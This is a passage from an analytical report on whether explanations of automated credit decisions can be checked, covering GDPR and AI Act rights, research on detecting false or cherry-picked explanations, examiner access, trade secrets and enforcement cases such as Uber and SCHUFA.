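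Freiesleben and colleagues propose that deployers should disclose the data they used and how much models disagree, let people test how different data would change the result, and accept additional evidence. They say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this already. The right to express a point of view supports submitting new facts, but a right to run such tests is less certain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result, but it did not give people a right to choose which changes to test.

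### What legal experts found missing

State and colleagues contacted about thirty legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, nine of whom completed valid questionnaires. The nine answered as in-house legal advisers at an imaginary bank. They considered two refused applicants whom the bank's model had classed as high risk, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other.

Each of the nine experts saw global SHAP scores, which describe the whole model, and two of three local explanations: SHAP scores for the applicant, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and rules from the program LORE. LORE produces one rule that explains the refusal and another that would lead to approval.

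| Explanation | Experts who saw it | What some found useful | What some found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Very little | Anything about the individual applicant; the training data; the final risk percentage |
| Local SHAP | 8 | An indication of where to inquire further | More detail on individual features; an explanation in plain text |
| DiCE | 6 | Details of the features; a chance to check the data | How the program chose its counterfactuals; help in assessing discrimination |
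| LORE | 4 | Clearer rules, according to one expert | The effect of changes other than the one suggested |

A small majority of the experts thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help someone contest the decision, but most judged them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. This fits Huang and Grote's analysis, since a counterfactual can help someone find an error in their data without revealing discrimination. One expert thought people could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation, which is plausible if they only need a reason to ask for a review.

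The answers were similar whether or not the model had been right about the applicant. The study had only four to nine experts per method, so it is better at identifying gaps than at ranking methods. It also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful, so it tested whether they were useful, not whether recipients could detect false ones.

### Górski's case for justifications

Górski goes further and calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally comply with a transparency duty and still give consumers nothing they can use. Some courts have accepted very general information. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required disclosure only of the weights a system gave to different factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. If income accounts for half of the weight on average, but an applicant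 was refused because of their credit history, those weights will wrongly direct the applicant's attention to income.

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* examines cases before European courts and data protection authorities, and argues that disputes about the GDPR's right to an explanation raise similar questions for the AI Act. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since made explanations based on averages hard to defend under the GDPR, because the Court requires an explanation of how the company reached the individual result.

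Górski wants consumers to receive a justification modeled on a court judgment, setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument leading from them to the decision. Judges must give reasons, but nobody expects them to disclose the brain activity behind their decisions. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should not be able to simply cite the score.

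A lender's justification for refusing credit could give the applicant arguments that SHAP scores cannot. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. To justify refusing someone for having recently moved house, a lender would have to argue that address history is relevant financial information, and the applicant could dispute that.

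A lender's letter does not have the same force as a judge's reasons. A higher court can set a judgment aside if the judge's reasons do not support the outcome, whatever the judge was privately thinking. But disproving the reason given in a lender's letter, or in a LIME or SHAP explanation, may not change the model's score, so the applicant still needs to know what the model used.

Górski partly anticipates this problem. Language models could write the justifications, but Górski acknowledges that the results might only seem convincing. Górski therefore suggests adding logical rules that record experts' knowledge of how the scoring system works, but these would help only if they described the system faithfully. A good justification would still depend on a technical explanation. Górski's criticism is most persuasive against raw formulas and average weights.

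### Readability, gaming and trade secrets

One expert in State and colleagues' study wanted explanations to include as much information as possible, while accepting that this could make them harder to understand. The European Court's demand for concise, intelligible information and the American advice against giving more than four reasons both favour short notices. A lender could accommodate both aims by stating the main grounds in its first letter and providing the complete data on request.

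A list of 200 recorded facts is also much easier to check than a list of 200 weights, because a person can spot a loan they never took out without understanding the model. For the two-flag rule, a complete letter would be short. It would give both grounds for the decision, list the recorded late payments and debt with their sources, and offer to rerun the rule if either entry is wrong.

Huang and Grote warn that people who know how a model works may change their data just to get the result they want. This is easier for privileged people, so it could increase inequality. How much such changes matter depends on the input. Someone who reduces their debt to satisfy the two-flag rule has probably become a safer borrower, so the lender loses little. But if a lender counted the age of an applicant's car, the applicant could borrow a newer car from a relative without becoming more likely to repay.

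Showing people the data behind a past decision reveals less about how to manipulate the next one than letting them query the model without limit. A lender could also let applicants test only corrections they can document, which would prevent most gaming and still expose errors that affected the result. But the same limit would stop Behm from testing whether a different personality score or race would have changed the decision, because neither test corrects a mistake in his file.

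Queries can also reveal trade secrets. A simple points score with 30 inputs has 31 unknown numbers, one weight for each input and a constant. Anyone who receives the exact score for 31 well-chosen files can calculate all 31 numbers. With a limit of five queries per person, seven applicants could pool their results and recover the formula. If the lender answered only "approve" or "refuse", each query would reveal much less, but applicants would not learn how close they had come. Complex models generally take more queries to copy. Huang and Grote add that queries may expose sensitive information. They therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, with its strictness depending partly on the stakes of the decision.

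According to Górski, courts applying the GDPR have generally let companies withhold source code and exact parameters while requiring them to describe the categories of data and the main factors. Withholding those details does little to hinder many challenges. A person who wants to correct a file needs their own data and the result of rerunning the model, which reveal very little of the formula.

Comparing many equally good models would be more expensive. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that each additional model would have to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability, and that reviewing everyone's new evidence could be a burden. They reply that it may be questionable whether a deployer should automate decisions at all if it cannot support people who want to contest them. A lender can use the same additional models for every applicant, which spreads the expense across many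 decisions. But reviewing new evidence takes staff time in each case, so a brief review is easier to justify for a €10 phone contract than for a mortgage.

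## Can the people affected detect a false explanation?

A refused applicant usually has only one decision, one explanation and her own file. She can check whether the facts the explanation states about her are correct, but not whether the lender's model used them, because many different models would be consistent with the information she has.

Suppose a refused loan applicant knows that the lender considers only three yes-or-no facts: late payments, high debt and renting. There are eight possible files, and a rule could approve or refuse each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Her refusal eliminates the 128 rules that would approve her file. The lender then tells her that it refuses everyone with late payments. If this is true, it settles the outcome for four of the eight files and leaves only 2⁴ = 16 rules. But three of those four files belong to other people, and her own file doesn't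 show how the lender would treat them. If the statement could be false, all 128 remaining rules are still possible.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make the same comparison for more realistic models. They ask which models fit a person's decision, and which of those also fit the explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might decide a random sample of other cases. They assume that the explanation is correct, and still prove that SHAP scores are uninformative about a decision tree (a model that applies a series of tests to the file) if the tree can be of any size. Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative about a model known only to be smooth. A sufficiently intricate model can match one explanation, or several, and still treat other applicants in any way.

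This is a strict standard, since an applicant given a true counterfactual still learns what would have happened with one other file. But she cannot generalise from it unless she already knows the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores become informative for decision trees with only a few questions.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the applicant to someone trying to enter a nightclub. The bouncer turns the person away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The person can confirm that their shoes are white and that they were turned away, but not that the bouncer turns people away for wearing white shoes.

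Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's inputs into those the provider is willing to mention and those it wants to hide, perhaps because the law forbids their use. They prove that nobody can tell from a single decision and its explanation whether a hidden input was used. Half of all possible rules that use no hidden inputs would have produced the same decision, and the provider's explanation could describe any of them. The proof holds even though they require every explanation to be true of the person's file and consistent with the outcome. Real explanations can be vaguer, and earlier research cited by Le Merrer and Trédan found Facebook's explanations of its advertisements incomplete and sometimes misleading.

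Comparing decisions with another person can expose a false explanation. If someone else in white shoes gets in, the shoes cannot have been the whole reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two files an incoherent pair if they match on every permissible input but receive different decisions. Such a pair always exists if the model uses a hidden input, and finding one proves that it does. But in the worst case, finding a pair requires searching every possible file, and a failed search does not prove that the provider was honest.

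To see how long a search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data with 24 inputs. They treated four inputs as discriminatory (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) and swapped their values between real applicants. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding any discrimination. (The usual formula for independent trials, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.99, gives 107 and about 1,700.) One applicant could not realistically test that many pairs, and a provider can block a user who tries.

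Strong discrimination is much easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 30% of women with matching files, and would also have approved each of those women if she had been a man. Then 30% of matched pairs are incoherent, and a tester who submits 13 pairs has a 99% chance of finding one. If the lender instead approves 54% of the women, only 6% of pairs are incoherent, and the tester needs 75 pairs for the same chance. Campaigners have long tested nightclubs similarly, by sending people who differ only in the characteristic suspected of affecting entry.

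### When the provider chooses the explanation

An applicant who cannot check the lender's explanation has to take it on trust. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that she often has no good reason to trust the lender. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most useful explanation (such as a company building a diagnostic tool with doctors), from adversarial ones, where the explanation could become evidence against the organisation that provides it (such as a bank refusing a loan). A refused applicant may also deal with the bank only once, whereas people learn to trust human experts through repeated dealings, in which a bad explanation damages the expert's reputation.

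Experiments have produced innocuous explanations for models that discriminated. Bordt and colleagues mainly argue that even a provider that does not intend to deceive can usually choose among several defensible explanations, because it selects the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data with which the method compares each person.

Each choice can change the explanation considerably. For a typical black box trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP scores could differ considerably for a patient who received the same prediction from both. Bordt and colleagues also invented an example with two groups of people, in which changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved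 almost all of the SHAP score from one feature to another, although the model and the person stayed the same.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional woman who is refused a loan. The lender tells her that it would have approved her if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked for two more years. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man. The lender had stated a preference for explanations with fewer changes, so it should have given her that one. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and receives the loan. Because the advice worked, she has no reason to suspect that the lender left anything out.

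Even a stated preference among counterfactuals may do little to constrain the lender if it can choose that preference after seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, one counterfactual changes an applicant's income and gender, while a second changes her income, type of employment and age. The first changes fewer facts, but the second is slightly closer to her file on a common measure of distance (1.025 against 1.044). Both standards are reasonable, and she would not know that the lender had a choice.

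Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for its decisions. They are right that there is no single correct way to divide responsibility among the inputs, but some reasons are still false. A lender that applies the two-flag rule and cites renting as its reason, for example, gives a false explanation. Regulation B also limits the choice of reasons, because it does not let a creditor omit a principal one. But its official commentary accepts more than one method of selecting reasons, so some of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues is lawful.

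### How a group could check

Refused applicants could pool their information, perhaps through a consumer organisation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people such a group would need. They assume that the group is a random sample of everyone the model assesses, that each member contributes their data, decision and explanation, and that nobody can submit invented files.

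They treat an explanation as a region of similar files together with a simple rule for that region. For example, a lender might explain that it refuses applicants who have late payments and owe more than €20,000. The region consists of everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is that the lender refuses them all. LIME fits this description too, because its formula is meant to hold for files close to the applicant's. The group then checks whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions:

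1. It sets a tolerance, for example that a rule may be wrong for up to 10% of the people in its region.
2. For each explanation, it finds the other members whose files fall within the region.
3. It compares the rule with the decisions those members received. If 200 members fall within the region and the lender approved 30 of them, the rule is wrong for 15%, so the explanation fails.
4. It calculates what share of the explanations fail.

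The third step works only if enough members fall within each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality of a set of explanations as the smallest share of all applicants that any region covers. If the locality is 10%, a group of 1,000 can expect about 100 or more comparisons for each explanation. If a region covers only one applicant in a million, the group will almost certainly have no comparisons for that region's explanation.

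They prove an upper and a lower bound on the size of group needed. For the upper bound, they give a procedure that uses some members' explanations as the ones to check and the remaining members' decisions to check them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, where λ is the locality, γ is the tolerance, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the margins of error the group accepts. Halving λ doubles the second term, and halving both margins makes the whole sum four times as large.

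The lower bound shows that a cleverer procedure would not help much. Unless the group's size grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, any method it uses will misjudge the share of bad explanations at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. The proof constructs models with different shares of bad explanations that look exactly the same until many members fall within one region, so combining rough results from many regions cannot make up for having few comparisons in each.

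### Why more inputs require more people

The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an explanation covers only people who resemble the applicant on every input, and half of all applicants resemble her on any given input. If the inputs are independent, the explanation covers one applicant in 1,024 with 10 inputs and about one in a million with 20.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a more general result using invented cases that lie on three spheres, one inside another. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. An explanation for someone on the outer sphere must use a flat boundary through a ball-shaped region. If the region is large, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. The explanation must therefore either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region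 or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. The last column of the table shows how many people a group would need to produce 100 comparisons on average.

| Number of inputs | Largest share of cases the region can cover | People needed for about 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | About 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | About 116 billion |

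With 20 inputs, the group would have to be many times larger than the world's population, and credit models can have hundreds of inputs.

These figures come from an example designed to be difficult, and the lower bound guarantees only that the group will fail to detect false explanations for some models. Real lending models may be easier to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the rules that Anchors produces can be checked for tables with few inputs. Their results do not cover SHAP, because its scores come with neither a region nor a rule. SHAP is harder for a group to check because members cannot use one applicant's scores to work out what should happen to other applicants and compare that with their own decisions.

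An explanation can also pass the check and still be false, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress. In the first section's example, every applicant with late payments or high debt is a renter, and every other applicant owns a home. If the lender tells the refused applicants that it refuses renters, every decision in the group will fit that explanation, however many applicants join. To detect the falsehood, the group would need to know how the lender treats a renter with neither late payments nor high debt, and no such person has applied.

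### What honest explanations are worth

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reaches more encouraging results by assuming instead that the auditor can submit invented files and that the provider answers truthfully with a decision and an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether a particular input, such as sex, ever changes the decision.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of files that differ only in that input until a pair receives different decisions. If one pair in 1,000 does, the auditor needs about 4,600 pairs for a 99% chance of finding one.

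For a model that adds up weighted inputs, a single counterfactual is enough to show which inputs have zero weight. The nearest file with a different decision changes each input in proportion to its weight, so only inputs with zero weight stay the same. Suppose a score is 3 × income + 4 × savings + 0 × age, in suitable units, and an applicant is 25 points short. The nearest approved file has 3 more units of income and 4 more of savings, which adds 9 + 16 = 25 points. Age stays the same, so the auditor knows that its weight is zero.

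This works only if "nearest" means straight-line distance. A lender that prefers counterfactuals that change few inputs would report that 6.25 more units of savings would have been enough. Income would then stay the same too, even though it affects the score. So the counterfactuals that are easiest for applicants to use can be less useful to an auditor.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the list of questions that led to the decision. Yadav and colleagues trained trees on credit data and counted how many queries an auditor needed, on average, to discover that the model used sex. With a tree up to nine questions deep, the auditor needed 17 queries with explanations and 176 with random testing. With a tree up to 15 questions deep, the figures were 54 and 905. Anchors do not help in the worst case, but on an income dataset, typical anchors more than halved the queries needed to work out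 a weighted-sum model.

How much work explanations save the auditor depends on the provider's honesty. If the provider answers every query with a model other than the one it uses for real decisions, the auditor cannot tell from the answers. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more work than they save. The number of files needed to verify how often an anchor holds grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the error the auditor wants to detect, while the number needed to test the decisions directly grows with 1/Δ. For an error of 1%, that is roughly 10,000 files against 100, before other factors. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations if the provider is likely to lie.

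Bordt and colleagues likewise advise examiners who can query a model to ignore its explanations and design their own tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor found nearly every planted flaw by querying models, but it also listed problems in almost every clean model. Ordinary applicants cannot run such tests because each has only one real file.

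### What a group can learn about a simple model

A group of ordinary applicants can learn a lot about a model that uses few inputs. Four people, one with each combination of late payments and high debt, could together reveal the whole two-flag rule. The number of applicants needed depends on how rare the rarest combination is. If that combination is high debt without late payments, and 5% of applicants have it, a random group of 90 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

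If a model has ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 possible files, some of which may describe nobody in the group. The members can still make progress if they know the model has a simple form. A decision tree that uses at most three yes-or-no inputs for each applicant sorts everyone into at most eight categories, however many inputs are available.

A group may attract mostly applicants the lender refused, because they are the ones most likely to have a complaint. If the lender claims to refuse everyone with late payments, only an approved applicant with late payments can disprove it, so a group of only refused applicants could not, however large it is. Approved applicants receive no refusal notice and have little reason to join, although the group needs only their data and decisions. The decisions must also come from the same version of the model, because an update between two applications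 can lead to different answers for similar applicants.

### Disclosures that would make checking easier

A lender could help by giving reasons specific enough to check against its decisions about other people. "Credit history" is too vague for a group of applicants to test, whereas "We refuse 97% of applicants who have late payments and owe more than €20,000" specifies whom the lender refuses and how often. If a group found that the lender had approved half of such applicants, it would have good grounds for a complaint.

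A counterfactual is easier to check if the lender discloses how it measures the size of a change and guarantees that no smaller change would have led to approval. One approved applicant whose file differed from the refused applicant's by less than the stated change would then disprove the guarantee. For a complicated model, the lender may not be able to test every possible change, but it could list the ones it tested. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure struggle to detect selective explanations afterwards. They recommend making explanations reproducible and fixing the procedure in advance, so that a lender cannot choose its measure after seeing the results.

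Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model is. For example, a lender could promise that a €1,000 difference in debt never changes a score by more than two points. An applicant who is ten points short would then know that reducing her debt by €4,000 could not be enough. Two applicants who differed only in debt, by €1,000, but whose scores were 15 points apart could prove the promise false.

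People also need a full list of the inputs, since they cannot compare files on a fact they don't know the model uses. Le Merrer and Trédan note that researchers counted up to 893 features in Facebook's advertising system. What-if access, which lets people test altered files on the model, would help further. Changing "rents" to "owns" in one refused applicant's file would expose the false explanation that no group of real applicants could detect.

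Providers worried about trade secrets might prefer to prove a claim about their model without publishing the model. Le Merrer and Trédan call for cryptographic methods that would allow this, similar to those that already let customers verify that a remote company has stored their data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a procedure in which the model's owner does most of the work and an auditor checks a small part of it. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs about 100 evaluations when the owner performs 10,000. The procedure verifies averages, such as the share of a lender's explanations that pass a given test, but not any one applicant's explanation.

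## What can regulators, courts and auditors check?

Regulators, courts and outside auditors with access to a lender's systems can often tell whether the model used the reasons stated in the lender's letter, which an applicant cannot tell from the letter alone. How much they can establish depends on what the lender must let them examine.

### What each kind of access allows

An examiner who can only submit files and read the outputs can test any counterfactual the lender has stated and look for influences the notice leaves out. But the examiner cannot be sure which model produces the outputs. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, point out that a company with a confidential model can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, swap models for particular inputs, or change the model after an audit.

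An examiner who has the code and the parameters (the numbers a model learned in training) can run a private copy as often as necessary, and the lender cannot adapt to the tests. By reading the code, the examiner can also learn things that no number of queries could reveal, such as whether a lender stops as soon as it finds late payments or always checks debt too. Even if the model is too complicated to follow, the code around it is usually readable. It shows which inputs the model receives, how the lender fills in missing values and where it sets the cutoff. If the model never receives information about housing, the examiner can tell without running any tests that "you rent" is a false reason.

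An examiner needs logs to find out what happened to a particular applicant, because the code and parameters don't show it. Logs can record the model version, the inputs it received, the cutoff that day and any step an employee took. Training data can help explain why the model learned a pattern. If a model penalises people who have recently moved, for example, the training data can show whether such people defaulted more often. That affects whether the lender can justify the pattern, but the notice can be faithful either way.

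### A check of one explanation

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%. It refused one applicant in March, giving late payments and a short credit history as the reasons. An examiner with full access could check the notice in four steps:

1. Retrieve the version of the model that ran in March, the exact inputs it received and the cutoff.
2. Run that version on those inputs and compare the result with the recorded risk of 31%.
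3. Change the stated reasons to values typical of approved applicants, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.
4. Restore the stated reasons and change factors that the notice does not mention, one at a time and in combination.

If the second step gives 27% instead of 31%, something is missing, such as an input nobody logged or an adjustment the lender made afterwards. The examiner has to find it before going on, because the later steps would otherwise describe a different decision. A match is more convincing if the applicant received the score in a letter at the time, since the lender cannot alter that letter.

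The remaining steps might give these results.

| File | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 31% | Refuse |
| No late payments | 28% | Refuse |
| Longer credit history | 27% | Refuse |
| Both stated reasons changed | 24% | Approve |
| Higher income | 30% | Refuse |
| Different postcode | 22% | Approve |

Changing both stated reasons reverses the decision, which supports the notice. But changing the postcode lowers the risk by nine points, more than changing both stated reasons does. The notice left out the factor with the largest effect. An examiner who stopped after the third step would have approved the notice.

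Inside access helps most with the fourth step. With 30 inputs and one alternative value for each, there are 4,525 ways to change up to three inputs. No applicant could submit that many files, but a computer can usually run them through a credit model quickly. Testing combinations matters because of cases like the two-flag rule.

The results still depend on which values the examiner substitutes and which faithfulness test they use. The model would return the same 31% if the late payments belonged to someone else with the same name, so the examiner needs bank statements or other outside records to check the inputs. If a loan officer made the final decision, rerunning the model cannot reveal the officer's reasons. The examiner can measure the effect of the postcode, but whether it was a "principal reason" and whether the lender may use postcodes at all are legal questions.

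Language models add another difficulty because they may give different answers to the same application. If a model refuses an applicant in seven out of ten reruns, the examiner can test whether removing a factor makes refusals less frequent. This shows whether the factor tends to influence the model, but not whether it influenced the original decision.

### When the vendor holds the evidence

The first step of the check often fails because the deployer never had the necessary records. According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies that use an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing. The software vendor, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the missing information. Providers also update or replace the models they host. A lender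 that recorded every input and the 31% score may therefore still be unable to reproduce the score.

A deployer's duty to explain does not by itself entitle it to the vendor's records, so its access depends largely on the contract. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible. For explanations, that would often be the vendor, because only the vendor can preserve and rerun an old version of its model.

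Colorado's act gives deployers some help by requiring developers to supply documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for use, and to announce material updates, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. The documentation describes the product rather than any individual decision. A landlord who knows that the vendor updated its software in June still cannot rerun the May version unless the vendor kept it.

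Developers and deployers in Colorado must keep for at least three years the records needed to demonstrate compliance. Federal credit law is less suited to this kind of check. Regulation B generally requires creditors to keep for 25 months an application, the information they used to evaluate it and the reasons they gave, but it does not expressly mention the model. Applicants have five years to sue, but a creditor that does not know of an investigation or a lawsuit can discard the file almost three years before that period ends.

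The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems. Disputes can last much longer than six months. CK won her first court ruling against Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

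### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had the evidence but argued that it was protected as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand it to the relevant data protection authority or court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part.

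Access must be decided case by case. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance how access and trade secrets will be balanced. The balancing also cannot leave the person with no information at all. Where possible, the company should use a form of disclosure that protects the secret. For example, a lender could disclose the applicant's own values and their effects while withholding the full formula.

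The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court that sees the secret material should verify that the company's explanation is true. The Court of Justice answered only that the authority or court must determine the extent of access. An authority or court that has the formula can compare it with the explanation, but the judgment does not require it to do so.

If the authority sees more than the applicant, she also has to trust its assessment. Under the EU's directive on trade secrets, a court hearing a lawsuit about the misuse of secrets can restrict documents and hearings to a small group and forbid its members to disclose what they learn. The group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A similar arrangement in a case like CK's would let her own representatives question the company's account. The directive does not cover requests for an explanation,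 so a court would need a basis in its national procedure.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should submit their trade secrets, and an extra burden on the authorities. Austria's data protection authority, the DSB, has little spare capacity. It reported 51 full-time posts and a budget falling from €6.1 million in 2025 to €5.9 million in 2026, while it took on new tasks in areas such as AI and platform work (DSB, 2025). A later newsletter described a noticeable rise in complaint cases in 2025 and fewer staff to handle them (DSB, 2026). Judging whether a scoring formula is secret, how much of it a person needs and whether the explanation matches the formula would take specialist work in every case.

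### Who can demand access

The possible checkers have different powers, and the main obstacle is different for each.

| Who checks | What they can demand | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | All the personal data and information it needs, from the company and from vendors that process data for it | Staff and budget |
| AI Act market surveillance authority | The developer's documentation and training data, and in some cases source code | It assesses the system, not the explanation that a person received |
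| US bank examiner | The bank's records and model documentation | Findings are usually confidential |
| Court in a private lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the claim | Somebody has to sue, with sufficient grounds |
| Colorado's attorney general | Evidence of compliance, including the three-year records | Before 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation first |

Data protection authorities have the broadest access for checking explanations. Their access extends to vendors that handle data on the deployer's behalf, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. They can also fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

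Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. For most lenders, this authority will be their financial supervisor. These limits make sense for product regulation, but a system can meet every technical requirement while the deployer sends false explanations. To enforce Article 86, an authority would also have to examine the deployer's letters.

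In the United States, bank examiners already work inside the institutions they supervise. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were asking banks hard questions about AI. Federal guidance has not set specific rules, but *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have tools they can use. One is the guidance on how banks should manage model risk. The agencies revised it in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*. A conventional credit-scoring model would probably still be covered, but a language model that reads applicants' bank statements might not be.

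The consumer group Better Markets objects that the OCC's framework ignores the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because examiners can have the power to test adverse action notices without any instruction to do so.

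Colorado leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to cure the violation, if a cure seems possible. A lender that sent out false reasons could presumably cure the violation by sending the right ones. The act creates no new private right of action, so an applicant who had spent a year fixing the wrong problem could not sue under it for the lost year. However, Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and provide a way to correct mistakes.

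Applicants can sue in federal court for a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Europeans can sue under the GDPR. But they may need evidence that an explanation is false before they can obtain the evidence that would prove it. According to the headnote of a 2025 German ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), a mere suspicion that information is incomplete or inaccurate does not entitle a person to more information, and a company may rely on trade secrecy to protect its algorithm. CK had more than a suspicion because D&B's two results contradicted each other, but most people given a false explanation have no such evidence.

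Other courts have been more generous to claimants. A second ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025) entitled a woman to learn which inputs affected her score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrecy did not prevent this disclosure, and that the feeling of powerlessness caused by an opaque automated process can justify compensation.

### What authorities and courts have done so far

Uber received the largest penalty for automated decisions about people. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated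 decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) dates the decision to 17 August 2026. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

The authority did not have to decide whether any explanation was faithful. CNIL, the French data protection authority, helped to analyse the evidence. According to its *Automated decisions* (2026), the suspensions counted as automated because no human took part in them. An examiner can establish this without knowing how the software calculated the risk of fraud. The finding about missing information rests on Article 13 of the GDPR, which governs what companies must tell people when they collect their data, not how they must explain an individual decision.

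It is also unclear how much of the fine will be upheld. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the published summary does not divide the amount between the two findings. Uber is also still contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million from 2023 and 2024, according to the article, which cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge. CNIL received the drivers' complaint in 2020, so the first decision on automated suspensions took about six years.

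Courts have dealt more directly with explanations, but mainly with what the explanations leave out. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a case in which a bank refused a man a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA gave him a score of 85.96%, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. In 2020, the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse accepted SCHUFA's general description of its scoring, but in November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed and ordered the commissioner to act. SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence on the man's score and explain how changes in those factors would have altered it, but it can keep its formulas secret.

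The court did not need to run SCHUFA's model to see that a general description was inadequate. Checking whether the new ranking is accurate will be harder. The applicant cannot check it without the formula, so the task falls to the commissioner, who had accepted the earlier explanation.

Austrian courts have also ruled on whether a company owes an explanation at all. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that one credit agency denied making automated decisions. The court rejected this because other companies relied heavily on the agency's scores. That finding concerns how lenders use the scores, not how the agency calculates them. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since held that the right to information about the logic requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect on the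 person, not just the possibility of such an effect. Someone who wants to check a score before applying for a loan may therefore have to wait for a refusal.

In published cases, no authority or court appears to have run a model to test whether an explanation was faithful. US bank examiners may have done so, but their findings usually stay confidential, so refused applicants would not know about it.

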